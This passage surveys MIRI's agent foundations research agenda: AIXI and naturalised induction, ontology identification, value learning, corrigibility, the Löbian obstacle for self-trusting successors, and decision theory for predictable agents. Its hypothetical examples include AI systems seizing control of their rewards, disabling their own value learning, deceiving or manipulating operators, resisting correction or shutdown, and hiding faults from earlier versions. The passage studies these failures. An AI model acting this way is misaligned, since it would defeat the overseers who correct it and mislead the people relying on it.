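Soares's historical examples therefore show that theory can come first, but not that it usually does, because he listed successes and did not count failed attempts. But the practical successes do not refute him, because their builders could tolerate mistakes, such as a bad chess program losing a game.

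### What unlimited computing power can hide

Another reader of the essay, Kaj Sotala, objected that assuming unlimited computing power could lead researchers to look in the wrong place, and he thought the diamond problem was an example. AIXI has unlimited computing power and can search for one true model of the world, so it seems natural to ask what happens when that model no longer contains carbon atoms. A real system would have to switch between detailed and rough models, depending on which was worth the computing time, and would need "carbon atom" to mean the same thing in all of them. Sotala expected ordinary AI researchers to solve this problem anyway, since any generally intelligent system would need a solution.

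Soares had already argued in the same discussion that extra computing power cannot make a problem harder, because one can always leave it unused. Sotala accepted that, but his objection was about what researchers pay attention to, and Soares did not answer it there. Soares did say he was not looking for exact solutions and expected any good answer to rely heavily on statistics. In a footnote to the essay, he suggested that a brute-force method for building models with several levels of detail would be easier to scale down than AIXI's way of learning.

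One of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers raised a problem with MIRI's work on logical uncertainty. MIRI had proved that a certain method would eventually reason well, but a system with limited computing could meet that standard and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as more computing would correct the error. The adviser wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, and preferred work like the discovery that a popular learning algorithm was systematically overoptimistic, which led to an improved version. Soares agreed that such work was valuable, but he expected machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI.

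These objections show that a solution in principle can leave out exactly what makes a real system unsafe. But MIRI did study one effect of limited computing power, which was logical uncertainty. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would have no such uncertainty, because it could work out everything that followed from what it knew. MIRI's algorithms for handling it were still far too slow to use.

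### Understanding without a proof of safety

MIRI did not think mathematical proof could guarantee that an AI was safe, though people often assumed from its heavy use of logic that it wanted such a proof. Others did propose something close to that, such as Self-Aware Systems, which called proof the best current technique for guaranteeing safety in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013). MIRI took a more cautious position later that year in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (MIRI, 2013). One of its examples was an encryption system for which Michael Rabin had proved in 1979 that an attacker could decrypt messages only by factoring a very large number. People called the system "provably secure", but the proof helps only if factoring such numbers is hard.

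In 2016 Soares agreed with a reviewer that people would most likely be unable to prove strong claims about the AI systems they built. He also thought that advanced systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI used logic because it was the main tool mathematicians had for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7", and it would switch to better tools when they existed. It wanted theory to help designers see when a method of abstract reasoning will work and when it will fail, as probability theory does for methods in machine learning.

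Soares and Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed that people would probably not have this kind of understanding of the first smarter-than-human systems. Soares thought he was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning such systems without that understanding, and more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of system came first. The change would have to be about as large as the one from expert systems to deep learning, and MIRI had six core researchers at the time.

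## What problems did the 2014 agenda set?

MIRI published the agenda as a technical report on 23 December 2014. Soares and Fallenstein described six research problems in it, and MIRI released a supporting paper on each. The last of these papers came out on 29 January 2015, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), and an annotated bibliography followed in February. By then the Future of Life Institute had cited seven of the eight documents in the research priorities attached to an open letter on AI, according to a comment under *MIRI's technical agenda*.

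In July 2016 MIRI renamed the report "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests". It wanted to distinguish the agenda from a parallel one it planned on machine learning, according to its *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The report appeared in May 2017 as a chapter of the anthology *The Technological Singularity*, according to MIRI's *Revisions* page. The six problems stayed the same throughout.

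### Three parts and six problems

Soares and Fallenstein began with three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, making it help its programmers correct their mistakes, and specifying good goals. The agenda has a part for each, and the first, highly reliable agent design (HRAD), contains four of the six problems. HRAD was the largest part because it offered the most questions that researchers could already work on, not because it mattered more. Soares and Fallenstein called a solution to value learning "vital".

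Four of the problems have a large literature of their own and need only a short statement here:

- Decision theory: A program will in fact take only one action. To say that this action is the best one, we need to know what would have happened if the program had done something else, and nobody had a satisfactory way to define that.
- Logical uncertainty: A person can know exactly how a complicated machine works without knowing where a ball dropped into it will come out. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who has already worked out all such consequences. How should a reasoner with limited time assign the probabilities?
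- Vingean reflection: An AI system might build a successor smarter than itself. How can it be confident in the successor's behaviour when it cannot predict every action the successor will take?
- Corrigibility: Most goals give an agent a reason to resist changes to those goals. How can designers build an agent that has no incentive to resist correction or shutdown?

The other two problems are realistic world-models and value learning. The table shows how the six depend on one another.

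| Part | Problem | Needs progress on |
|---|---|---|
| Highly reliable agent design | Realistic world-models | Logical uncertainty, decision theory |
| Highly reliable agent design | Decision theory | Logical uncertainty |
| Highly reliable agent design | Logical uncertainty | None of the others |
| Highly reliable agent design | Vingean reflection | Logical uncertainty |
| Error tolerance | Corrigibility | None of the others |
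| Value specification | Value learning | Realistic world-models, corrigibility |

MIRI started on problems that depend on solving logical uncertainty while it was still unsolved. Soares and Fallenstein thought, for example, that work on Vingean reflection could show what kind of logically uncertain reasoning an agent would need.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The problem of realistic world-models is to say precisely what it means for an agent to learn about and act well in a world that contains the agent. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) started from two existing theories that solve an easier version of the problem.

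Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff described in 1964, is an idealised method for predicting the next digit in a stream of ones and zeros. The agent's hypotheses are all the computer programs that might be producing the stream. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the weight and simple explanations count for more. After seeing each digit, the agent discards every program that would have produced a different digit. The probability it gives to the next digit being 1 is the share of the remaining weight held by programs whose next digit is 1.

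Suppose the stream so far is 0101 and only two programs are left. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 15 bits long and writes 0101 followed by only ones. The shorter program has 2^5 = 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the agent gives a probability of 32/33, or about 97%, to the next digit being 0. In the real method, infinitely many programs remain and some never finish running, so no computer can carry it out. But Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if any computable probability distribution generates the stream, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

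In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter combined this method with decision theory to get AIXI. On each turn, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation that includes a numerical reward. It weights programs as Solomonoff's agent does. Then it considers every course of action up to a fixed number of turns ahead, calculates the expected total reward of each, and takes the first step of the best one.

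Hutter and Shane Legg later used the same ideas to define a measure of intelligence. The score of an agent A is

LH(A) = Σ 2^(−length of M) × R(A, M)

where the sum covers every program M that could be the agent's environment, and R(A, M) is the total reward that A collects in M. (Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward stays between 0 and 1.) AIXI gets a very high score on this measure, though its fixed horizon can mislead it. Soares imagined a button that costs 1 point to press, pays 10 points at the very end of AIXI's horizon and costs another 100 points one turn later. AIXI would go on pressing it for ever.

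Hutter knew that nobody could run AIXI, and in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) he described it as closer to a formal definition than an algorithm. He still considered it a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem. But Soares wrote in the LessWrong discussion of the agenda, *MIRI's technical research agenda*, that AIXI "does not in fact solve the problem", even with unlimited computing power.

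### An agent inside its own world

Soares's main complaint was that both theories put the agent outside its environment. Observations come in and, in AIXI's case, actions go out, but nothing else passes between the two. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe the game is simulating him. A real AI system runs on hardware that is part of the world, and the world can damage or change that hardware.

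Soares illustrated this with a game called Heating Up. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or crack the box open and take all ten, but working out how to crack it requires an enormous amount of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot from computing. So the agent's reward depends on how much it computes as well as on what it does. Hutter's theory cannot represent this game, because its environments respond only to the agent's actions.

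Limiting the agent to programs that run for, say, at most a million steps per turn does not fix the problem. Checking all of those programs takes the agent far more than a million steps, so any world that contains the agent must run for more than a million steps per turn. The agent has therefore ruled out every world in which it exists. This problem depends on logical uncertainty because an agent inside the world has to reason about something too big for it to simulate.

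AIXI also has trouble modeling other agents like itself, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out. A second AIXI is too hard to compute to be part of any environment the first one considers, so if the two meet, neither has a correct hypothesis about the world.

MIRI called the missing theory naturalised induction. To match Solomonoff's theory, it would have to specify which possible worlds contain a given agent, which of those worlds count as simple, and how to score the agent's predictions. Each of these is hard to define. The set of possible worlds has to include the real one, even if today's physics is mistaken. Scoring is difficult because an agent inside the world can build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict, and it is unclear whether it should get credit for doing so.

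In the LessWrong discussion, commenter Mark Friedenbach objected that the human mind has no naturalised induction algorithm either. People use a collection of rough methods and keep learning new ones, and he thought an AI could do the same. This is good evidence that a system can be intelligent without a theory of naturalised induction, but the agenda had already allowed for that. Soares and Fallenstein expected that poorly understood methods might well produce a superintelligence, and they worried that nobody could then align it. Friedenbach doubted that a humanlike intelligence could be reliably aligned at all, because its goals drift as it learns, but neither side had much evidence on this.

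The problem is still open, though there has been progress. The most direct repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. Wyeth and Hutter proved that some sequences of actions prevent this version from learning even a trivial environment that repeats each action back to the agent. They do not know whether the agent would ever choose such actions. They preferred a version that MIRI's researchers built in 2015, in which AIXI's hypotheses can include agents as powerful as itself. That version still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would handle an agent that improves itself.

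### Diamonds and the wrong physics

AIXI also has the wrong kind of goal for MIRI's purposes, because its rewards depend only on what it observes. Like the cleaning robot that covers its camera, an agent rewarded for smiling faces in a video stream could keep a photograph of smiling people in front of the lens. Its programmers could punish it for trying this, but a sufficiently capable agent would then behave well only until it could take control of the rewards. Soares concluded that a measure of success has to depend on what happens in the world.

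This is why Soares's diamond-making computer had to search its own model of the world for carbon atoms. Soares and Fallenstein called the general problem ontology identification. An ontology is the set of basic things a model contains. Peter de Blanc had raised the problem in 2011. The agenda also uses diamond as its example, which sets aside the much harder question of what people value. *Ontology identification*, an article on the Alignment Forum, also gives the agent unlimited computing power and a world without similar agents, to isolate the problem from nearly all others.

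The programmers believe that the world is made of atoms. They define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that finds carbon atoms in the agent's model. Then the agent learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no atoms as basic objects, so the tool finds no carbon. If the agent is 99.9999% sure of the new physics, then in nearly all the worlds it considers possible, no action produces any diamond. Its choices depend entirely on the remaining 0.0001%, the worlds in which carbon atoms really are basic objects hidden somewhere. It might spend all its resources looking for them.

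We would like the agent to recognise that a nucleus with six protons is what its programmers meant by carbon. Nobody knew how to write a general rule for this, and quantum mechanics makes the match between old and new concepts even less exact. Soares suggested that the agent could keep the original examples of diamond and reinterpret them whenever it found a better model. He also thought the agent would need models at several levels of detail, since people rarely think about things atom by atom. He considered both ideas promising but far from usable.

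### Why not just list what we want?

Even a perfect solution to the diamond problem would let programmers state only simple goals. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) considered a superintelligence whose goal is to cure cancer without harming the patient. This goal does not rule out stealing resources, covering the countryside with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments. The system might understand that nobody wanted this, but understanding an intention does not create a motive to follow it. For example, people who know that sex evolved for reproduction still use contraceptives.

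In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training a system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then building an AI to produce as much recognised happiness as possible. Soares replied that the AI would make huge numbers of mechanical dolls that imitate happy people. Programmers could add a rule that only real humans count, but the AI might then drug them. If they banned drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. Each rule blocks one route, but the AI keeps the same goal and looks for another. Hibbard later accepted that the proposal was flawed.

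A system has no reason to protect anything its goal leaves out. Hibbard's goal is to maximize the number of happy-looking figures, regardless of their size or moral worth. Small dolls take fewer resources to make than people, so the system would get the highest count by making tiny figures with no moral worth. Soares concluded that people could not safely write out a full list of what matters. He assumed, without defending it, Yudkowsky's thesis that human values are complex and that omitting one of them could destroy most of what we care about.

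### Learning values from examples

Nobody can write a rule that picks out cats in photographs, but a program can learn to recognise them from labelled pictures. Soares proposed that a system learn values in a similar way. The system would build a model of the world, people would label some outcomes as good or bad, and the system would learn to rate the rest.

Outcomes are harder to label than pictures. If the labels refer to parts of the system's world-model, they may lose their meaning when the model changes, as in the diamond example. If they refer to what the system observes, the system first has to work out which things in the world the labels are about.

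Learning can also go wrong when the examples do not cover a case. Soares retold a parable about a program that learned to spot tanks hidden in woods. It did well on photographs held back for testing but badly on new ones. All the pictures with tanks came from a cloudy day and all those without from a sunny day, so it had learned to detect brightness. A similar problem could arise if people labelled scenes of happy humans as good and scenes of pointless suffering as bad. Both "happy humans matter" and "things that look like happy humans matter" fit these labels. A smiling doll labelled as worthless would distinguish between them, but people could easily forget to include one. Testing might not reveal the mistake, because people who overlooked something in the training examples will probably overlook it in the tests too.

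Soares wanted the system to notice such gaps and ask about them, which he called ambiguity identification. But the examples leave almost everything open, so a system might spend weeks asking whether wind patterns and altitude matter, and its programmers might lose interest before it asked whether people need brains. He suggested studying how humans learn concepts from very few examples.

A system might also choose to stop learning. If it currently rates dolls highly and predicts that more labels would lower that rating, removing its own learning mechanism would lead to more dolls. This is why value learning depends on corrigibility.

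A more ambitious approach is to have the system model its operators and work out what they want. An existing technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's goals from behaviour, but it describes those goals in terms of observations. Soares gave the example of an operator who asks a system to hide a friend from danger. The system could abandon the friend, report that all is well and use the resources it saved to make the operator's life nicer. The operator would observe a better result but would be horrified by the truth. The system might also manipulate its operators into wanting things that are easier to provide. Programmers cannot simply forbid it to influence the operators, because every question it asks influences them to some extent. Soares thought this approach would be critical in the long run but saw little that researchers could do about it immediately.

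### What the agenda left out

Soares and Fallenstein considered program verification "absolutely crucial" for reliable software but left it out because they thought the field was too crowded. *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (2015), a guest post for the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that the field also had significant funding already.

Soares and Fallenstein also mostly set aside ethical questions, such as whose values a superintelligence should learn, whether children, animals or future people should count, and what it should do when people are unsure what is right. They called the last question a philosophical problem rather than a technical one. They warned that a superintelligence could put unprecedented power in the hands of a few operators, but proposed no research on how to prevent that.

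The agenda did not study any existing AI system. Friedenbach asked how far projects such as CogPrime, a design for human-level AI, would have to get before MIRI worked with the people building them. Soares answered that he would take note of any project that began to resolve the questions in the agenda. He did not think current designs were close enough to general intelligence for safety work on them to be useful later, and he expected the solution to take more than "deeper neural networks".

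## How can an AI trust a successor smarter than itself?

People may create a superintelligence indirectly, by building a less capable system that improves itself or designs a successor. Much then depends on how well the first system judges the later ones. Soares and Fallenstein called this problem Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself. If a system could work out everything its successor would do, the successor would not be smarter. The system therefore needs a general argument that the successor's decisions will be good.

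MIRI studied the problem mainly for agents that reason by formal proof. Engineers often use formal logic when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. Soares and Fallenstein thought an AI might use similar methods before making a risky change to itself.

### Löb's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules are so exact that a computer can check any proof. One example is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, and sound if everything it proves is true.

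Logicians can encode statements and proofs as numbers, so a system that includes basic arithmetic can express claims about its own proofs. Kurt Gödel proved in his second incompleteness theorem that such a system, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, goes further. Let T be a system of this kind and φ any statement. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

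The theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove φ. It also proves that if "φ is false" contradicted T, T would prove φ. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. This means that "φ is false" contradicts T, so T proves φ.

In other words, T can vouch for its own proofs of a statement only if it already proves the statement.

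### An agent that acts only on proofs

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent of this kind. It has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof, follows the suggestion if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the default action. Anyone who believes that T is sound can see that this agent will do at least as well as its default.

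Suppose the suggestion is to replace the agent with a successor of the same design that has a cleverer suggesting component. The agent then needs a proof along these lines:

1. The successor's code shows that it will take either its default action or an action it has proved to be at least as good.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. The successor will therefore do at least as well as its default.
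4. The successor's default is at least as good as the agent's own default, so the replacement is acceptable.

People can accept step 2 because they believe that T is sound, but the agent has to prove it in T. If the successor also uses T, then by Löb's theorem T can prove step 2 only if it already proves that every possible action is at least as good as the default. That would make the default the worst policy, which is normally false. So if T is sound, the agent cannot finish the proof, and it rejects a successor that people can see is safe.

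This is the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) described in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* after refining the work at the November 2012 workshop. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

The obstacle also affects an earlier design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares pointed out that such a machine cannot even prove that a change is better than staying as it is, because it cannot rule out that its own proof system is inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so the unchanged machine might happen to approve the best possible policy.

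Adding step 2 to T as an axiom would make T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares used the procrastination paradox to show that this problem is more than a technicality of formal logic. In the paradox, an agent wants a button pressed but does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a sound argument that someone will press it later still. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. The agent reasons the same way at every later moment and never presses the button.

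An agent that uses ZFC cannot trust its later self in this way, so it presses the button immediately. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents a mistake, and a good solution has to remove the obstacle without allowing that mistake.

### Successors that never run out of trust

The obvious remedy, giving each successor a weaker formal system than its parent's, works for only a limited number of replacements. Start with ZFC and call it T0. Let T1 be T0 plus the axiom that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 add the same axiom about T1, and so on. An agent using T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5. After seven replacements, the agent uses T0 and cannot justify another successor by the same argument. Each generation also has a weaker logic than the one before, even though the goal is to build smarter systems.

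One could start with a very large number instead of seven, and an Open Philanthropy adviser suggested something similar in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Soares replied that MIRI was neither planning to run such agents nor simply unwilling to pick a big number. He said the running down was a symptom of a gap in the theory of reasoning, which MIRI wanted to understand. The adviser also suggested letting an agent improve one component at a time, but Soares said MIRI had tried this and found it did not help.

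In 2013 Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound formal systems in which each one trusts the next, so an agent can keep approving successors indefinitely. The trust covers only certain claims, roughly those of the form "this condition holds at every step", where a computer can check the condition. The claim that the AI does not destroy the world up to time t, for every t, can take this form.

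Fallenstein's other approach, parametric polymorphism, keeps the decreasing strengths but replaces the fixed starting number with a variable. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) explained a version called "model polymorphism" with the example of an operating system that can replace itself but must never overwrite a certain file. The system could require every new version to copy the old update-checking code exactly. People would then have to verify the checking code only once, but the system could never improve that code.

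To allow such improvements, the system installs a new version only with a proof that, for every t, assumptions of strength t imply that the new version is "safe for t updates", meaning that it and its successors leave the file alone through t updates. The current version needs assumptions of strength t + 1 to trust that proof, but it also has one more update ahead of it than the new version does. Assumptions of strength t + 1 therefore imply that the current version is safe for t + 1 updates. This is the same kind of claim it requires of its successors, so they can use the same argument in turn. Each update uses up one level of strength but also leaves one fewer update to cover, and nobody has to choose a value of t in advance.

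### What Fallenstein and Kumar built

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a Cambridge computer scientist and MIRI research associate, implemented this idea in HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic (HOL). A proof assistant is a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step. According to its announcement *New paper* (2015), MIRI wanted the implementation because working only on the theory could give its researchers a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties lay.

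Kumar and others had already described HOL's logic inside HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar called the described copy "inner HOL" and the system containing it "outer HOL". The earlier work had shown that whatever inner HOL proves is true in all of its models, which are the mathematical structures that satisfy its axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar built a model in which each statement of inner HOL means the same as the matching statement of outer HOL. So if inner HOL proves a statement, it is true in that model, and the matching statement is true in outer HOL.

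By Gödel's theorem, this requires an extra assumption, in this case about very large infinite sets. A strongly inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable size that cannot be reached from smaller sets, either by taking all the subsets of one or by combining a smaller number of them. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that such a size exists. If one does exist, it provides enough sets to build the model. Fallenstein and Kumar showed that if a proof assumes n of these cardinals, nested one inside another, then its conclusion is true provided that n + 1 of them exist. These are the levels of strength in the operating-system argument. To cover every number of updates at once, they needed a stronger assumption. It is enough to assume that a still larger infinity, a Mahlo cardinal, exists, as set theorists often do.

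Their program was about 1,800 lines long, with another 1,000 lines of supporting proof. Given a suitable statement, it automatically produced the theorem that if the statement is provable in inner HOL, it is true in outer HOL. The work also exposed difficulties that were not obvious from the theory. The main one arose because HOL allows statements that leave the type of object open, such as a theorem about lists of anything.

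The operating system remained a hypothetical example. Open Philanthropy's external reviewer, who thought well of the paper overall, noted that it contained no case study of self-updating software. Fallenstein and Kumar apparently had not built a proof checker that could run inside HOL, either. A self-updating program would need one to check the proofs that came with its updates. They had implemented the new part of the reasoning but had not tested whether the method would work at a realistic scale.

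The Future of Life Institute paid for a follow-on project, which Kumar led. In September 2016 Soares reported that it was going slowly because HOL itself needed more development. MIRI hoped the project would encourage researchers who verify software to develop tools for programs that change themselves.

Kumar later told Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, that his team had tried to model an agent that used model polymorphism in Botworld, a simple simulated world. They built much of the groundwork and learned what a prototype would require, he said, but proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection in HOL was a massive undertaking.

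### Would a real AI need such proofs?

Christiano, who had helped refine the tiling work in 2012, came to doubt that the problem was especially important for safety. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he considered an AI that shares our values and estimates things as well as people do. When it thinks about building a successor, it has to estimate that successor's value, just as it estimates other quantities. If the AI is good at estimating, it will not consistently rate safe successors too low or dangerous ones too high.

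Christiano argued that people trust themselves because of experience, not because of an axiom. He thought an agent should treat its own judgement like a wise colleague's, as strong evidence that could still be overturned by further evidence. On this view, Gödel's theorem causes no particular difficulty. He expected researchers either to solve the rest of the problem on the way to human-level AI or to be able to leave it safely to such an AI.

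One reply is that even a small chance of error matters a great deal if an AI changes itself billions of times. Christiano thought tens of changes was more realistic. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and by then the earlier design work is obsolete. Older versions could also watch new ones operate, though this would be less reassuring if a faulty successor hid its fault. Christiano considered such errors the biggest concern, but he thought it was fairly easy to avoid a bug that subtly changes a program's goal while leaving it behaving almost as intended.

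Another worry is that designers might leave out some valid way of reasoning, and that the AI would then build successors that reject it too. Christiano replied that an effective reasoner will adopt any way of reasoning that leads to correct predictions.

Two of Open Philanthropy's advisers also doubted that the obstacle would matter in practice. One cited Christiano's argument, and the other expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and use proofs only occasionally. Soares largely agreed with the first adviser. He thought principled probabilistic reasoning probably wouldn't face the same problem, since people more or less manage to trust themselves. MIRI aimed to turn that intuition into a theory, and he pointed to logical induction as a recent success.

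He did not accept the argument from rules of thumb, writing that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that would not work, the approximation probably will not work well either. MIRI had some evidence that probabilities alone do not remove the difficulty. The probabilistic logic from the 2012 workshop, of which Christiano was the lead author, was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems. But that logic had a built-in rule about its own probabilities, so its failure is weak evidence about trust that an agent learns from experience.

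After Soares's concession, the case for studying the Löbian obstacle rested on what it might teach about self-reference in general, rather than on the claim that a real AI would probably run into it. The new reason was weaker and much harder to check.

### Work since 2017

MIRI's researchers continued to study self-trust. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveyed it as one of several difficulties for an agent that is part of its own world. Demski later returned to tiling, this time studying agents that maximise expected utility and do not require proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credited Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. But Armstrong had not shown that agents that reason probabilistically would preserve their own design.

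They sketched results for updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. They assumed that an agent's reward depends only on its outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. If the agent chooses its whole plan at the start, there is a short proof that it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because any plan that includes self-modification has the same outward effect as some plan without it. But this agent has already made all its later decisions, so it never faces the original problem of having to trust a decision it cannot predict.

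A version that makes each decision separately is closer to that problem. The proof must then also assume that the agent's separate choices fit together well, an assumption Demski and colleagues called "bold and unjustifiable". They tried replacing it with several narrower ones, including that the agent expects its later choice, made jointly with the present one for the best result, to be at least as good as any it could fix now. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows this last assumption to be only approximately true. Any error carries through to the result without growing, but it has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, and nobody has shown that it will.

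A reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's 2024 appeal for help with this research, preferred to avoid the hardest part of the problem. An AI might become very powerful while its basic learning method stayed fixed, in which case it would never have to approve a new one. This resembles the operating system that always copies its update-checking code, and has the same drawback.

Salib (2026) argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, without using formal logic, that the familiar reasons for people to fear more capable AI also apply to an AI considering whether to improve itself. He concluded that such an AI will probably avoid doing so unless it fails to see the danger or has solved the alignment problem. MIRI had treated an agent's refusal to approve a safe successor as a fault in the theory, but in Salib's argument, an AI that cannot tell whether its successor is safe has good reason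 to refuse.

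## How should an agent choose when others can predict it?

An AI system is a program, so anyone with a copy of it can study the code or run it to see what it will do. MIRI's researchers wanted a theory of choice for agents that others can predict in this way. They thought that following the standard theory, causal decision theory, would lead such agents to make bad choices.

### Playing against a copy

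In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagined that both players are copies of the same deterministic program and know it. Each player's payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

An agent that follows causal decision theory judges an action by its effects. The copy chooses separately, so the agent cannot affect the copy's choice. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so both copies defect and each gets 1.

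Soares and Fallenstein objected that this calculation relies on outcomes that cannot happen. The copies will do the same thing, so the only possible payoffs are 2 each or 1 each. The argument also works for imperfect copies. If the other player matches the agent's choice 90% of the time, cooperating yields 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and defecting yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Many philosophers still think it is rational to defect, even against a perfect copy.

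A causal agent, however capable, would only partly correct the mistake itself. If it knows that someone will copy it tomorrow, it has a reason to turn itself into a cooperator today, because the copy will inherit the change. Once the copy exists, the agent no longer has that reason, so it never protects itself against people who already have its original code. Suppose such a person can release a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million, and will release it only if he predicts that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so a causal agent pays. He predicts this and releases the virus, which he would not have done to an agent that was sure to refuse.

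### What if the program did something else?

A deterministic program can produce only one output for a given input, so supposing it produces another is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. MIRI's researchers called such suppositions logical counterfactuals, and the agenda's problem in decision theory was to make sense of them.

Ordinary logic does not help, because it counts every "if" statement with a false first part as true. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, and it takes the $5. Then "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" counts as true. An agent that chooses by proving things about itself might prove this statement, take the $5 because of it, and so make it true. Demski and Garrabrant called this the five-and-ten problem.

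Agents that reason with probabilities have a similar difficulty. An agent that follows evidential decision theory judges an action by what it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. Suppose such an agent can take either $1 or $100 and almost always takes the $1. It takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray disturbs it, and then it needs a $1,000 check-up. For this agent, taking the $100 is evidence of a $900 loss, so it keeps taking the $1. Demski and Garrabrant found that forcing an agent to try each action occasionally does not reliably fix such mistakes.

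These problems look easy to an outside observer, who can imagine replacing the agent with a different program. The agent cannot do this from inside, because it cannot observe how the world depends on its own choice. Demski and Garrabrant concluded in 2019 that people do something in this situation that nobody yet understands.

### Cooperation by proof

Programs that can read each other's code can sometimes cooperate without a general theory of counterfactuals. The simplest method is to cooperate only with exact copies, but then adding a comment to one program's code ends the cooperation. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if both do this, neither simulation ever finishes.

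Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program called FairBot. It looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise defects. If its proof system is sound, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates. When two FairBots meet, it seems equally consistent for both to cooperate or for both to defect. In fact they cooperate:

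1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.
2. Their code shows that if A is provable, then B is true, and if B is provable, then A is true.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, each part is provable, and both are true.
4. The proof system can establish step 3 itself. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "A and B".

Löb's theorem, which had prevented an agent from trusting its successor, here guarantees that the two FairBots cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft. It holds even if the FairBots use different programming languages or, within limits, different formal systems.

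FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. To fix this, Bárász and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates, earning 3. The researchers looked for a sense in which one such program could be the best, but found several obstacles.

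These proofs put no limit on how long a program can search for a proof. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gave a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to show that FairBots with a large enough search limit still cooperate. Researchers still use the FairBot argument, for example in an appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025). But the players must read each other's code and prove things about it, which would be very hard for a large learned system.

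### Opponents as capable as oneself

An agent that cannot prove what its opponent will do has to estimate it. But if each agent tries to calculate the other's action, each needs to be more powerful than the other. Two AIXI agents have this problem when they interact.

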